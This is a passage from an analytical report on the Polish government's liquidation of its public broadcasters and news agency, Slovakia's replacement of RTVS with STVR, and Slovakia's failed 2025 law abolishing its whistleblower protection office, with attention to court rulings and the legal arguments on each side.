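| January | Warsaw court | Records the liquidation of PAP |
| Early 2024 | Court registrars | Refuse at first to record the liquidation of TVP and Polskie Radio |
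| By mid-February | Regional courts | Have recorded the liquidation of all 17 regional companies |
| 8 April | Warsaw court | Records the liquidation of TVP |

The Lublin company's liquidation was registered only after the liquidator challenged the registrar's first decision (Notes from Poland, *All Polish state-owned radio stations are now officially put into liquidation*, 2024). In April 2024, Polskie Radio was the only company whose status was still unresolved.

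The courts mostly accepted the liquidations but mostly rejected the dismissals of 19 December. Krzysztof Lyszyk, a commercial lawyer quoted in Notes from Poland, saw the same pattern. Both measures let the same minister replace the same managers, but the dismissals contradicted a specific rule about who appoints the boards. The decision to close a company normally belongs to its owner, and no rule clearly gave it to anybody else.

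KRRiT and the National Media Council both argue that this overlooks the companies' purpose. Parliament named TVP and Polskie Radio in the Broadcasting Act and gave them a public mission, so in the Council's view only parliament can close them. This argument seems serious, because it would be odd if a minister could use a shareholder's resolution to end what parliament had required by statute. The government's best answer is that the companies never stopped carrying out their mission, but this effectively concedes that the liquidation was not meant to close them.

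A registry court is also poorly suited to testing motives, because it mainly checks whether the right person took the decision in the right form. The American and Philippine judges who compared the duties of old and new offices could ask whether a reorganisation was genuine. Polish courts could not make that comparison, because liquidation created no new office and the same company continued with "in liquidation" added to its name.

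When a registrar refused to register Polskie Radio's liquidation, the company replied that it was still in liquidation, because the shareholder's resolution had opened the procedure and an entry in the register would only record it. The minister's liquidator continued to act while the complaint against the refusal was pending.

KRRiT used the uncertainty to pressure the new managers. It distributes the licence fee, and on 7 February 2024 it decided to pay the companies' share into a court deposit until the registry rulings were final. Polskie Radio's liquidator said the company did not receive nearly 70 million zlotys as a result. The day after TVP got its registry entry, its liquidator demanded almost 142 million zlotys plus interest. Prosecutors began investigating KRRiT's chairman, Maciej Świrski, according to Radio Kraków's *Prokuratura wszczęła śledztwo ws. niedopełnienia obowiązków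 i przekroczenia uprawnień przez przewodniczącego KRRiT*.

### Why the Tribunal's own standing was in dispute

On 18 January 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government could not use the companies code to dissolve TVP and Polskie Radio or put them into liquidation. It also held that dismissing their management boards under the code had no legal effect. Judge Jarosław Wyrembak said that liquidation required legislation and that only the National Media Council could dismiss the boards.

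Sienkiewicz declared within hours that the ruling had "no legal significance", for reasons set out in Notes from Poland (2024). Wyrembak was a so-called doubler, a judge whom the PiS majority had put in a seat that its predecessors had already lawfully filled. The ministry also considered the presiding judge, Julia Przyłębska, to be wrongly appointed as head of the Tribunal. Two other judges on the panel, Krystyna Pawłowicz and Stanisław Piotrowicz, were former PiS members of parliament who had helped to change the media law they were now interpreting. Sienkiewicz also cited Polish and European judgments that no longer treated the Tribunal as a lawful court.

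The objection to Pawłowicz and Piotrowicz would be sound in any country, since people should not judge laws they helped to make. The objection to Wyrembak is stronger, because if he had no right to the seat, the panel was not properly composed. None of these four judges had sat on the panel that ruled against PiS's media law in December 2016, so the government could rely on the earlier judgment and reject the later one without contradicting itself.

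Although the Tribunal was badly composed, many legal experts who did not support PiS shared its doubts about the dismissals, as did the registry court that had refused to record them a week earlier. The Tribunal's view of the liquidations found much less support among other courts.

The dispute also left Poland without a constitutional court whose rulings both sides accepted. PiS had filled the Tribunal with its allies, and the government then treated the Tribunal's rulings as void. A government that can decide for itself which constitutional rulings count has wide freedom, even if it is right about the judges. However, the courts that registered the liquidations after 18 January had also declined to follow the Tribunal.

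### Still in liquidation in late 2026

In July 2026 KRRiT called the procedure a "sham liquidation". The companies were hiring staff, commissioning programmes and planning investments, including a new building for TVP's regional station in Olsztyn. KRRiT has an interest in describing the procedure this way, but there is little doubt about these activities, and the government has never said that it wants to close the broadcasters.

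Public funding has also resumed. TVP received 1.15 billion zlotys in state grants between January and early August 2026, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Ćwierć miliarda w wakacje. TVP znów wsparta z budżetu państwa* (2026). KRRiT is paying out the licence fee again and expects to transfer about 603 million zlotys to the public broadcasters in 2026. Sienkiewicz had justified the liquidation by citing a loss of funding. Subsidies on this scale largely undercut that reason, although occasional ministry grants are less secure than a guaranteed budget.

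Polish Radio reported that a government official had told a regional station the companies would leave liquidation when their finances were stable. He expected this to happen after the government had implemented the European Media Freedom Act and President Karol Nawrocki had signed the bill. The end of the liquidation therefore depends on a president from the opposing camp.

According to KRRiT, TVP Info had 73% fewer viewers in November 2025 than two years earlier, and in 2024 the new main evening news averaged 700,000 to 900,000 fewer viewers than the programme it had replaced. KRRiT blames the takeover. But people who liked the old, partisan programmes would probably have left any neutral replacement, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the journalism got better or worse. TVP's critics also include people who want the government to reform it. In October 2026 an association of media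 workers asked Tusk to pass the media law and complained about TVP's management, programmes and payment problems, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Niech pan przerwie agonię TVP". Apel dziennikarzy do premiera Tuska* (2026).

Prosecutors have so far sided with the government. In October they refused KRRiT's request to investigate the liquidation as a sham, and KRRiT said it would appeal to a court (Lemaniak, *Media publiczne w likwidacji. Prokuratura podjęła decyzję*, 2026). On 17 November the Warsaw prosecutors closed most of a separate investigation requested by PiS politicians. They found that Sienkiewicz had not exceeded his powers in December 2023, because parliament's failure to restore KRRiT's role after 2016 had left a gap that he could fill with company law. The decision is not final, and the prosecutors are still examining whether switching off the channels caused TVP a financial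 loss (WirtualneMedia.pl, *Zmiany władz TVP, Polskiego Radia i PAP. Prokuratura umorzyła część śledztwa*, 2026).

The prosecutors' decision is the clearest official support for the gap argument. But they were deciding whether a minister had committed a crime, and a minister can misread the law without committing a crime. Their decision also does not undo the registry court's refusal to record TVP's new management.

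### A media law that has not reached parliament

The culture ministry published a bill in December 2025 that would abolish the National Media Council and return its powers to KRRiT, which would grow from five members to nine. The Sejm would appoint four members, the Senate two and the president three, and a third of the seats would come up for renewal every two years. Nobody who had belonged to a political party in the past five years could apply. KRRiT would hold competitions for some seats on the broadcasters' supervisory boards. The state budget would provide at least 2.5 billion zlotys a year in place of the licence fee.

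The bill would itself abolish the National Media Council, whose members have fixed terms, and add four seats to KRRiT. Both measures can change who is in control. Media Freedom Rapid Response nevertheless supports ending the Council, which it regards as a central part of PiS's capture of the media, and thinks a larger KRRiT would be harder to capture. It wants the government to reform KRRiT before giving it the new powers, so that a politicised regulator doesn't gain control of the broadcasters. KRRiT complains that the ministry ignored its comments on the bill.

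The bill stalled inside the government. The finance ministry objected that it would cost about 25 billion zlotys over ten years and named no source for the money, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Ustawa medialna utknęła* (2026). In July 2026 Tusk blocked it, reportedly because he feared losing control over what the public media broadcast. The ministry has since split it into three smaller bills and is waiting for his consent. People around him now say they fear that Nawrocki would veto any useful change, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ustawa medialna czeka na ruch premiera. Donald Tusk zwleka* (2026), which relies on the radio station RMF FM.

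The National Media Council still exists, and its relations with the governing majority seem to have improved. On the same day in September 2026, the Sejm accepted the Council's annual report and rejected KRRiT's, as WirtualneMedia.pl's *Sejm przeciw sprawozdaniu KRRiT. Ale za informacją o działalności RMN* (2026) reported. Rejecting KRRiT's report can lead to all its members' terms ending early, but this also depends on the president, and in October 2025 Nawrocki kept the members in office by accepting their previous report. The procedure has ended KRRiT's term only once since 1993, in 2011, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

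### Whether captured media can be repaired this way

Tusk's coalition had a majority in the Sejm but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. Duda remained president until August 2025, and his successor, Nawrocki, is also close to the opposition. If the government had insisted on passing a statute first, PiS's managers might have run public television for its whole term. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's party could rewrite the media law in 2026 without this obstacle because it had won two-thirds of the seats.

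The fear of a veto is realistic. In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a bill to change how members of the National Council of the Judiciary get their posts, saying it would deepen the "legal chaos" in the courts. The government announced a plan to bypass that veto too, according to Notes from Poland's *President vetoes bill reforming judicial body at heart of Poland's rule-of-law crisis* (2026).

Waiting would also have had a drawback, because local and European elections were due in the first half of 2024 and TVP had spent years campaigning for one party. The government could also argue that it owed little respect to the National Media Council's exclusive powers, because they rested on the same exclusion of KRRiT that the Tribunal had condemned in 2016. On this view, strictly obeying the law would have protected an unlawful arrangement and benefited the party that had made it.

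The main objection is that the next government will own the same shares, so its culture minister will be able to open a liquidation, name a liquidator and take control within a day. Most registry courts have already accepted the procedure. Any new government can also defend the move by saying that its predecessor captured the media, which will often be partly true.

The precedent set by the 2023 liquidation matters most when a government lacks the president's support. A party that controls parliament and has a friendly president does not need it, because it can remove the broadcasters' managers by statute, as PiS did in 2015. When the president is not friendly, the veto is one of the few protections the broadcasters have from a new majority, and liquidation bypasses it. The voters who elected a president from another party might reasonably have wanted that protection, even if in 2023 it mostly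 protected PiS.

The claim that ordinary law was impossible would also be stronger if the government had tried it. By November 2026 it had not sent a media bill to the Sejm, so neither president had had one to veto. A veto would have delayed the coalition somewhat, but it would have shown the public who was blocking reform. Ministers understandably did not want to spend months on a bill they expected to fail. But the liquidation lasts until a law passes, so it has no natural end if the government does not propose one.

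This affects whether the takeover counts as repair. A government can defend removing a captured board as a regrettable but brief step if an independent body then chooses the new managers. That was a plausible plan in 2023. Three years later, liquidators still ran the companies, although the minister had introduced liquidation as an emergency measure. If the report that Tusk fears losing control is accurate, the arrangement has become convenient for him, as critics of doubtful repairs predict. If he is only worried about a veto, he could still let the bill go to the Sejm and see whether it is vetoed.

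Even without the president's signature, the minister could have made the liquidation less risky by announcing an end date when he opened it, or by letting journalists' organisations and universities propose the liquidators. Neither step would have satisfied PiS or resolved the legal doubts about the dismissals. But a future minister who wanted to copy the method would have had to accept the same limits or justify dropping them.

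## Slovakia's public broadcaster, replaced in 2024

Six months after the takeover in Warsaw, Slovakia's government replaced its public broadcaster by statute. Unlike Tusk, Prime Minister Robert Fico could legislate without being blocked by a presidential veto. The new president, Peter Pellegrini, had led one of the parties in Fico's coalition, and 76 of the 150 members of parliament could have overridden a veto.

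On 1 July 2024, Act 157/2024 abolished Radio and Television of Slovakia (RTVS) and created Slovak Television and Radio (STVR). It also ended the terms of the whole RTVS council and removed the director-general, Ľuboš Machaj. His five-year term had begun in August 2022 and would have run until August 2027. TVKOMPAS.cz's *Slovenský telerozhlas RTVS bude mít od srpna nového ředitele, zvítězil umírněný kandidát* had described him as a moderate whom the parties chose as a compromise, unlikely to annoy progressives or conservatives much.

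### From announcement to abolition

Fico and the culture minister, Martina Šimkovičová, announced the plan on 11 March 2024, according to JURIST's *Slovakia parliament approves controversial law to restructure public broadcaster*. International IDEA's *Parliament approves law to abolish current public broadcaster* (2024) reports that RTVS journalists protested and that the government dropped some parts of the bill, including a politically appointed council to coordinate programmes. The government kept the provision ending the sitting officeholders' terms early.

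Parliament passed the bill on 20 June. All 78 members present voted for it, according to TASR's *Parliament Okays Creation of Slovak Television and Radio* (2024). Lewkowicz's *Słowacja* (2024) explains that the opposition parties had left the chamber because they believed Fico wanted control of the broadcaster. Pellegrini signed the Act on 30 June, and it took effect the next day, when the official gazette published it.

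That same day, 46 members of parliament challenged the Act before the Constitutional Court. In their petition, *Návrh na začatie konania o súlade právnych predpisov a pozastavenie účinnosti zákona* (2024), they complained that there had not been even one day between the Act's publication and its entry into force. They also wrote that the government had skipped public consultation by citing a rule for fast-track bills, although parliament had never fast-tracked this one. The Act was not a surprise, since the public had known about the plan since March, but there was no obvious emergency and three months would have been long enough for a consultation.

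### What STVR took over

The successor clause in *Zákon o Slovenskej televízii a rozhlase a o zmene niektorých zákonov* (2024) transferred RTVS's rights and duties, money, property, employees, radio frequencies and licences to STVR. STVR kept RTVS's 2024 budget and internal rules until it adopted its own. References to RTVS in other laws became references to STVR. The new name reversed the order of "radio" and "television". The law made no transitional arrangement for Machaj or the council.

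| | RTVS | STVR |
|---|---|---|
| National television services | At least two | At least three |
| Radio services | At least four | At least four |
| Council | Parliament elected all members | The culture minister appoints four members and parliament elects five |
| Director-general | Parliament elected, for five years | The council elects, for six years |
| Ethics commission | None | Nine members who advise the council |

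The old law gave RTVS nearly the same tasks (Slov-Lex 2010). The 46 members of parliament argued that the only real changes concerned the council, the choice of director-general and the ethics commission, and that parliament could have made them all by amending the old law. They seem to be right, since the Constitutional Court later wrote that the television and radio services had stayed the same.

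The most important change is in who appoints the council. The Constitutional Court noted in its order of February 2026, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky*, that parliament alone elected the members from 1992 to 2024 and that the 2024 Act gave a ministry a role for the first time. The culture minister picks three experts and appoints a fourth whom the finance minister proposes. Candidates need a master's degree and five years' experience, but the Act has no criteria for choosing among those who qualify. Parliament elects the other five by a simple majority of the members present, so a governing coalition can fill all nine seats.

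Parliament also elected the old council, so the coalition could have won control of it in time, but abolishing it let the coalition fill every seat at once. Eight press freedom and broadcasting organisations warned of this before the vote in CPJ's *Media freedom groups call on Slovakia's Parliament to reject public broadcasting bill*.

The council now elects the director-general after a public hearing, whereas parliament used to choose him directly. This could have made him more independent, but the council may also dismiss him if it has refused twice in a row to approve his development plan or his budget. A council that wants a different director-general can therefore create the ground for removal itself. It must give him written reasons, and he can go to court. Machaj had neither safeguard because his post ceased to exist.

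### Ten months under an interim head

Under the Act, the speaker of parliament appoints an interim head to run STVR until the council elects the first director-general. Igor Slanina, who had led Media RTVS, a company belonging to the old broadcaster, took over on 1 July 2024. His mandate was to end on 30 September but was extended to the end of the year. In December Peter Žiga, the deputy speaker temporarily running parliament, extended it to 31 March 2025, according to TASR's *Slanina to Stay at Helm of STVR Temporarily Until March 2025* (2024). In March he extended it again, to 30 June.

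On 12 May 2025 the council finally elected Martina Flašíková. She got seven votes and Slanina, who had also applied, got two.

The Act set short deadlines for most steps but none for parliament to elect five of the nine council members. The minister had a month to appoint the other four. Once all nine were in place, the council had to meet within 15 days and invite applications for director-general within another three days. TASR's *Slanina to Stay in Charge of STVR, Temporary Mandate Extended Again* (2025) reported that parliament did not fill all five seats for months because the coalition parties disagreed.

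This suggests that nobody planned the long delay. But the coalition had little reason to hurry, since it had already removed Machaj and the head of parliament could choose who ran STVR in the meantime.

An interim appointment without a firm end date replaces a protected official with an unprotected one. Slanina depended on a politician who renewed his mandate for about three months at a time and could have replaced him by letting it lapse. He also had reason not to annoy the coalition because he wanted the permanent job, which he did not get. This does not prove that he softened any programme, but the risk of prior compliance is greater for someone in his position than it was for Machaj.

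The eligibility rules for the interim post were also looser. A regular director-general may not hold party office, sit in parliament or run a media business. The interim head needed only full legal capacity, a clean criminal record, a degree and five years' management experience, so the Act itself did not stop the speaker from choosing a party official.

The Act limited him to day-to-day business and barred him from signing contracts for investments, production or broadcasting worth more than €200,000. That limit is sensible for a caretaker who stays a few weeks, but over ten months it can delay larger productions and repairs at a broadcaster of this size. The 46 members of parliament also objected that there was at first no council to supervise him.

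The drafters knew how to avoid such a gap, since the same Act lets a council member whose term has expired stay on until a successor arrives, and has two deputies run STVR together if a later director-general leaves early. Parliament could have applied the first rule to Machaj and the old council to keep them in place until their successors were ready. They would still have left before their terms ended, but the coalition would have had a reason to settle its disagreements quickly.

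### The government's reasons

According to International IDEA, Fico said the change was necessary because of RTVS's "political bias and conflict with the government". Bias would be a serious reason to close a public broadcaster, but conflict with the government is a poor one, since a broadcaster that investigates ministers will often be in conflict with them. The culture ministry made a similar case in its report on the bill, citing "negative experiences" with the old law (Richter, 2024, *The Act on the public broadcaster enters into force*). The ministry also wanted television and radio to develop independently of each other, and experts from two ministries to monitor the broadcaster's spending.

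Critics replied that the government had not shown the bias it alleged. The Slovak media monitoring group MEMO 98 wrote in *Mediálna normalizácia, diel štátne médiá* that the coalition had no real arguments, and pointed to the media regulator's decisions. RTVS journalists warned that the law could become a "tool for political control of RTVS for any government in power".

Even if RTVS was biased, the Act dealt with this only indirectly. The same journalists kept making the programmes under new superiors, who might correct a bias or introduce the opposite one. The argument about separate development is also weak. Slovak Television and Slovak Radio manage their own finances inside STVR, but neither is a legal person and one director-general runs both. Spending is a better argument, because the state pays for most of the broadcaster's work, though putting one finance ministry expert on the old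 council might have been enough.

The Act also guarantees STVR at least 0.12% of GDP a year, and never less than the year before. This gives it some protection against financial pressure, though the government had cut the contribution from 0.17% in December 2023.

Fico's coalition could have made a stronger argument from history, because RTVS was itself created by abolishing and replacing earlier institutions. In 2010 a centre-right coalition that had just replaced Fico's first government merged Slovak Television and Slovak Radio into RTVS and refilled all the governing posts. In 1992 another new majority ended the sitting council's term a few months after an election. The Constitutional Court described both cases and noted that nobody had challenged either change in that court. The 2010 law at least combined two institutions, while the 2024 law replaced one with another much like it. But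 a future government that wants to remove Flašíková, whose term runs until 2031, will be able to cite all three changes as precedents.

### The Constitutional Court's questions

The 46 members of parliament also asked the court to suspend the disputed provisions, but the new system went ahead. On 11 February 2026, more than nineteen months after receiving the petition, the court paused the case and sent questions to the European Court of Justice. Most of them concern the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation whose rules on public broadcasters have applied since August 2025. One is whether Slovakia broke its duty of loyal cooperation with the EU by replacing the broadcaster shortly before those rules applied.

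The Constitutional Court's preliminary answer is no, because parliament has full power to set up the public broadcaster anew. It added that, under its case law, complaints about a term ending early because an institution disappears or changes generally fail.

The example it gave does not support this well. The leaders of the Supreme Audit Office had five-year terms when a constitutional amendment lengthened the term to seven. Parliament declared their posts vacant after five years, and the court upheld this. They had served the full term parliament had elected them to, whereas Machaj had served less than two years of his. An earlier ruling on another director-general's dismissal is more relevant. The court held that the post was not a public or elected office in the constitution's sense, so the constitutional right of access to such offices did not protect her.

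The European Court of Justice had taken nearly the opposite view of András Jóri's removal in Hungary, but EU law already required an independent data protection authority at that time. Machaj lost his post thirteen months before the EU's rules on public broadcasters applied.

The Slovak judges were much more critical of the council. They noted that its members included an adviser to the prime minister and the top civil servant at the culture ministry, and they doubted that the Act makes the council independent enough of the government. They may therefore reject the appointment rules but accept the broadcaster's replacement, which would not help Machaj. The case was still pending in October 2026, and his original term may well end before the court rules.

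### The new council, the dismissals and the news

In April 2026 the council elected Peter Benčurík, who by then headed a section of the culture ministry, as its chair, according to State Media Monitor's *Slovak Television and Radio (STVR)* (2026). Igor Gallo, a council member who had chaired the old RTVS council, objected that a chair from the ministry could not act objectively. The deputy chair, Lukáš Machala, also a senior ministry official, replied that Benčurík had not worked there when he joined the council.

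In March 2026, STVR dismissed about 60 of its roughly 1,700 employees, including several who had been active in a strike committee. Five press freedom groups said the dismissals seemed to be retaliation against critics of the management. Those dismissed included nine editors, but also camera operators, technicians and economists, so retaliation probably does not explain every case.

The evidence on news coverage is mixed. MEMO 98 found in February 2026 that the government and its parties received 71.3% of the political coverage in STVR's main news, slightly less than on the commercial channel TV Markíza. The channels differed more in tone. STVR's coverage of the government was 9.8% positive and 6.2% negative, while Markíza's was 6.6% positive and 20.5% negative. MEMO 98 had opposed the Act, but it applied the same method to every channel. A study that STVR commissioned from the firm Media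 Tenor found no problem with balance in 93.9% of 716 reports.

The share of people who consider the broadcaster objective fell from 27.9% in early 2024 to 18.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Flašíková attributes the loss of trust to declining trust in the media generally, according to Teraz.sk's *Flašíková* (2026). That may explain part of the fall, but the share was already low before the broadcaster was replaced, and it fell by almost a third.

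In June 2026, Machaj and other former heads of RTVS started a campaign for public-service media and sharply criticised STVR (Michalko, 2026, *Machaj, Hroncová či Maďarič vyzvali na zmeny v STVR*). In an STVR press release (2026), Flašíková rejected many of their claims but agreed that a public-service broadcaster does not belong to politicians.

The media regulator has rejected several complaints against STVR and upheld others. In October 2026 it warned the broadcaster over a discussion programme with Šimkovičová, the minister who appoints four of the council's members, as guest. The presenter had used her own opinions to support the minister, according to Novinky's *STVR porušila zákon. Moderátorka během diskuse se Šimkovičovou podporovala ministryni* (2026).

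The regulator was nearly replaced, as RTVS had been. In November 2025 members of parliament from the Slovak National Party, a coalition party, proposed replacing its nine-member council with an office under a single head whom parliament would elect and dismiss. The bill passed its first reading, but the party withdrew it in September 2026 because the coalition could not agree on it. In the meantime, the government had also tried to abolish the country's whistleblower office.

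## Slovakia's whistleblower office, 2025–2026

In December 2025 Slovakia's parliament passed a law to replace the Whistleblower Protection Office, much as it had replaced the public broadcaster the year before. But this law never took effect, parliament repealed it three months later, and the office's chair, Zuzana Dlugošová, kept her post.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2025 | The government approves the bill and requests a fast-track procedure |
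| 9 December | Parliament adopts the law |
| 10 December | 63 opposition deputies petition the Constitutional Court |
| 11 December | President Peter Pellegrini vetoes the law |
| 12 December | Parliament overrides the veto |
| 17 December | The Constitutional Court suspends the law |
| January 2026 | The European Commission opens proceedings against Slovakia |
| 12 February | The government discloses a delay to an EU payment of €590 million |
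| 4 March | The coalition announces that it will repeal the law |
| 17 March | Parliament repeals it |
| 6 May | The Constitutional Court closes the case |
| 8 July | The Commission announces that it has closed its proceedings |

### An office that had fined a minister

Parliament created the office in 2019 because labour inspectors had not protected whistleblowers well enough under an earlier law, according to Prosecutor General Maroš Žilinka's opinion, *Stanovisko generálneho prokurátora Slovenskej republiky* (2026). When an employee reports a serious crime at work, a prosecutor can grant her protected status. Her employer then needs the office's consent for most employment measures she does not agree to, including dismissal and transfer. The office can also suspend a measure against a whistleblower without this status, unless the employer shows that the measure is unrelated to her report.

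Parliament elects the office's chair for a single seven-year term from candidates nominated by the government. It can remove her only if she loses her clean criminal record, a court limits her legal capacity, she takes up an incompatible post, or she does not do the job for six months in a row. The same rules protect the deputy chair.

The office had twice penalised the interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, over his treatment of police whistleblowers. He had suspended several without consulting the office and later unlawfully reassigned three others. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Government Abolishes Whistleblower Protection Office, Alarming EU and Civil Society* reports that his ministry then proposed the law that would abolish the office. This looks like retaliation, though a ministry that employs many protected officers also has a practical reason to want different rules.

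### What the law would have done

The Constitutional Court set out the law's main clauses in its December order, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-48* (2025). The law would abolish the old office on 1 January 2026 and transfer all its rights and duties to a new Office for the Protection of Victims of Crime and Whistleblowers. It would also end the tenure of the chair and deputy chair that day, partway through their seven-year terms. The speaker of parliament would name an interim head to run the new office until parliament elected its first chair, but the law set no deadline for that election.

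The government would still nominate candidates for chair and parliament would still elect one, as Arab News' *Slovak parliament passes law to abolish whistleblower protection office* (2025) reported. The coalition therefore gained little from the new appointment rules, though abolishing the office gave it an early vacancy.

The successor clause, usually the least controversial part of such a law, would have given someone chosen by a single politician immediate access to files on whistleblowers while the office was conducting proceedings against the interior ministry. The 63 deputies argued that this endangered the confidentiality that EU law requires. Róbert Dobrovodský, the ombudsman, made the related point in *Stanovisko verejného ochrancu práv ku konaniu ústavného súdu o súlade právnych predpisov* (2026) that people had revealed their identities to the office expecting its head to be elected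 in the regular way, with a term that outlasted political changes. Even an interim head who kept the files confidential would not have met that expectation.

The new office had one added task, compensating victims of violent crime, which it would take over from the justice ministry. This was a smaller role in helping victims than its name suggested because, as Žilinka pointed out, the police, the courts and accredited support organisations would have continued to provide all other help.

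The law also weakened whistleblowers' protected status. Prosecutors and other authorities would have to keep checking whether a whistleblower's report still qualified for protection and whether she had made it in good faith. Her employer could prompt a check, and if the report failed it, the authority would have to withdraw her protection.

Two coalition deputies, Tibor Gašpar and Michal Bartek, proposed major changes to the bill at 7:59 p.m. on 8 December, the evening before the final vote. Among other things, they deleted a rule under which employers could have asked for a review of existing protections within 30 days, because they worried it was retroactive. But under Slovak law, new procedural rules apply immediately to existing cases unless a transitional rule provides otherwise, so the deletion did not spare people who already had protection. Critics estimated that about 100 whistleblowers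 could lose protection, according to Arab News.

### The government's case

Slovak law allows a fast-track procedure only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to fundamental rights or the risk of serious economic damage to the state. The government said it had to act quickly to stop ongoing violations of the dignity of crime victims and whistleblowers. The 63 deputies replied that it had cited no actual case or court ruling as evidence of these violations. The government also did not explain why putting victims' compensation and whistleblower protection in one office would help.

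The government had made a better argument in December 2023, when it proposed very similar changes to protected status. It said whistleblowers were overusing or abusing that status, above all in the police. It withdrew the bill in February 2024 and said it would deal with the problem through the ordinary procedure. Reuters reported that Fico has defended his coalition's measures more generally as improving accountability or correcting the previous government's abuses against political opponents.

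The complaint about protected status had some basis. A whistleblower who is denied protection can ask a higher authority to review the decision, but an employer cannot challenge a decision to grant it. Žilinka opposed the law but acknowledged that prosecutors had noticed a gap in the old rules, which gave them no clear power to end protection if they later found that the report had never met the conditions. An employer has a fair grievance if such a mistake means needing permission for years to reassign someone.

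Prosecutors and other authorities grant protected status, and the office only decides what employers may do to people who have it, so replacing Dlugošová would not have stopped a prosecutor from protecting the wrong person. Parliament could have changed the conditions for protection without changing the office, as the government had planned in 2023.

The merger is also harder to defend on efficiency grounds than Spain's was. Žilinka saw no real overlap between employment protection and compensation for violent crime, and thought parliament had added the second task as a pretext. Pellegrini objected that the change would further fragment help for victims, without enough money or staff. In his veto letter, he asked parliament to drop the whole law instead of amending it.

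The office had little chance to respond. Parliament's constitutional committee refused Dlugošová's request to speak, and the human rights committee did not meet because its coalition members stayed away.

### A dismissal in the form of a general law

The deputies' main argument about the officeholders was that parliament had used a law to dismiss two particular people, when a law should set general rules. In their view, this law made no significant new rules for the office. The new office would have the same powers over whistleblowing and continue the same cases, so they argued that parliament was only renaming the old one and replacing its leaders. They said the real aim was to remove Dlugošová because her office's work had hurt members of the government.

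The deputies relied on two parts of the constitution. Article 1 makes Slovakia a state governed by law, which they took to require general laws. Article 30 gives citizens equal access to public office, and the Constitutional Court has held that this includes protection against unlawful removal. The deputies argued that a fixed term would mean little if parliament could end it by a law that applied to one holder. They added that the two officials would have no dismissal to challenge in court, which had also been András Baka's problem in Hungary.

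Žilinka agreed, and wrote that lawmakers must not use legislation to make personnel changes.

Any law closing an office with a single head affects one identifiable person, which is the difficulty with this argument. The Constitutional Court calls such provisions "measure norms", meaning that they do one thing when they take effect and then have no further application. It does not regard them as unlawful for that reason alone. If it did, parliament could never close such an office during its head's term, even if the office was no longer needed.

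The objection is much stronger when the institution's work continues. If parliament had passed the law without the termination clause and the clause on the interim head, Dlugošová would still have headed the office in January, with a longer name and one more task for the office. Nothing else in the reform required her to leave, so it is fair to treat the end of her term as a separate decision about her. This test does not require guessing what individual members of parliament wanted.

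The result is different under another test. Victims' compensation is a real additional duty, which would have counted for the government in Utah but probably not at the European Court of Justice.

It is less certain that EU law protected Dlugošová's term at all. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires "independent and autonomous" reporting channels, but it defines these words by how a channel keeps information complete, confidential and available for later investigation. The definition does not mention fixed terms. The "complete independence" at issue in Jóri's case gave the Court a stronger basis for protecting his term. Žilinka cited the rulings on Hungary and Spain and concluded that Slovakia could reform the office only after its leaders' terms had ended. His conclusion goes further than the ruling on Spain, which allowed a merger during members' terms.

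### Suspending a law before its publication

The deputies petitioned the court the day after parliament adopted the law, and updated the petition after the override. Pellegrini still refused to sign, according to *Slovak President Pellegrini says he won't sign legislation dismantling Whistleblowers Protection Office* (Sybera, 2025). But the constitution does not require the president's signature on a law that parliament has passed again after a veto.

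The constitution bars the Constitutional Court from reviewing bills, and the official gazette had not yet published the law. The court decided that the text was no longer a bill, because parliament had finalised it and the state now had to publish it. The constitution uses the word "law" at that stage too, for example where it allows the president to return one to parliament. The court had suspended a reform of criminal law at the same stage in February 2024.

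It also found a precedent from 2012, when Germany's constitutional court postponed new duties under a telecommunications law that had not yet appeared in the gazette. The law had left companies one day to prepare.

Timing matters when a law abolishes an institution, because once the old office is gone and its head has lost her post, a court has nothing left to suspend. The Slovak court had refused to suspend the clauses that removed the broadcaster's leadership because they took effect on the day the petition arrived. In February 2025 it also declined to suspend new rules on dismissing the heads of the statistical office and the health care supervisory authority, partly because the rules had already been used.

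Dlugošová was therefore lucky with the timing. The court ruled on 17 December, the gazette published the law on 18 December, and the law was to take effect on 1 January. The government's first draft might have left less time, since the heading of a clause that the coalition later deleted referred to changes taking effect on the day of publication. If the abolition had taken effect on publication, and the gazette had published the law straight after the override on 12 December, the office could have disappeared before the judges met. The court's power to suspend unpublished laws would not have helped, because the law would already have been published.

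A reasonable objection to this power is that it lets judges stop a law that an elected parliament has just passed twice, before anyone has applied it and without a full hearing. The court acknowledged this and wrote that suspension must not become a way for those who lost a vote to delay the result. However, a suspension can be reversed, while a court that waits may later have to decide what to do about a new office, its head and a year of its decisions.

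### The court's reasons

The constitution allows a law to be suspended only if it could threaten fundamental rights, cause considerable economic damage or have other serious, irreparable consequences. Most of the December order concerned whistleblowers who already had protection. They had taken the risk of reporting a crime under one set of rules and could not go back on that decision, and the new checks would probably have applied to them from January. The judges reasoned that when the state "invites" someone into a protected position, it needs an adequate public interest to change that position suddenly.

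The judges also had serious doubts about whether deputies had been able to debate the law properly, given the late amendments. Procedural faults alone rarely justify suspending a law, but this law would have immediately abolished an office, which would be difficult to undo.

The court distinguished the case from one in 2020, when it had refused to suspend a new ground for dismissing the head of the Judicial Council. In that case, he kept some protection because the council's members still had to vote to dismiss him. The 2025 law would have removed Dlugošová and her deputy automatically.

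The judges then compared the two possible mistakes. If they let the law take effect and later found it unconstitutional, the rules for whistleblowers and employers would change twice in a short time, first to the new ones and then back. If they suspended the law and later upheld it, the rules would change only once, but later than parliament wanted. They also thought a sudden transfer of compensation cases could disrupt payments to crime victims.

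The judges suspended the whole law because the procedural doubts affected all of it and the office's powers were closely connected. In their reasons, they said little about Dlugošová's right to finish her term. She benefited from an order that mainly protected other people, and an official whose replacement does not affect anyone else's rights might find it harder to get such an order.

### Why the coalition gave up

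According to TASR's *MORNING NEWS HIGHLIGHTS* (2026), Fico said "We stand by this law" when he announced the repeal on 4 March, but added that the coalition had to respect the court's decision. He also complained of "legislative deadlock".

The protests seem to have had the least effect. A few hundred people gathered outside parliament after the first reading, and the coalition then passed the law twice. Fico's government had faced many protests since 2023 over other measures, such as replacing the broadcaster. The protests against this law may have drawn attention to it abroad, but it is hard to find a direct effect on the coalition's decision.

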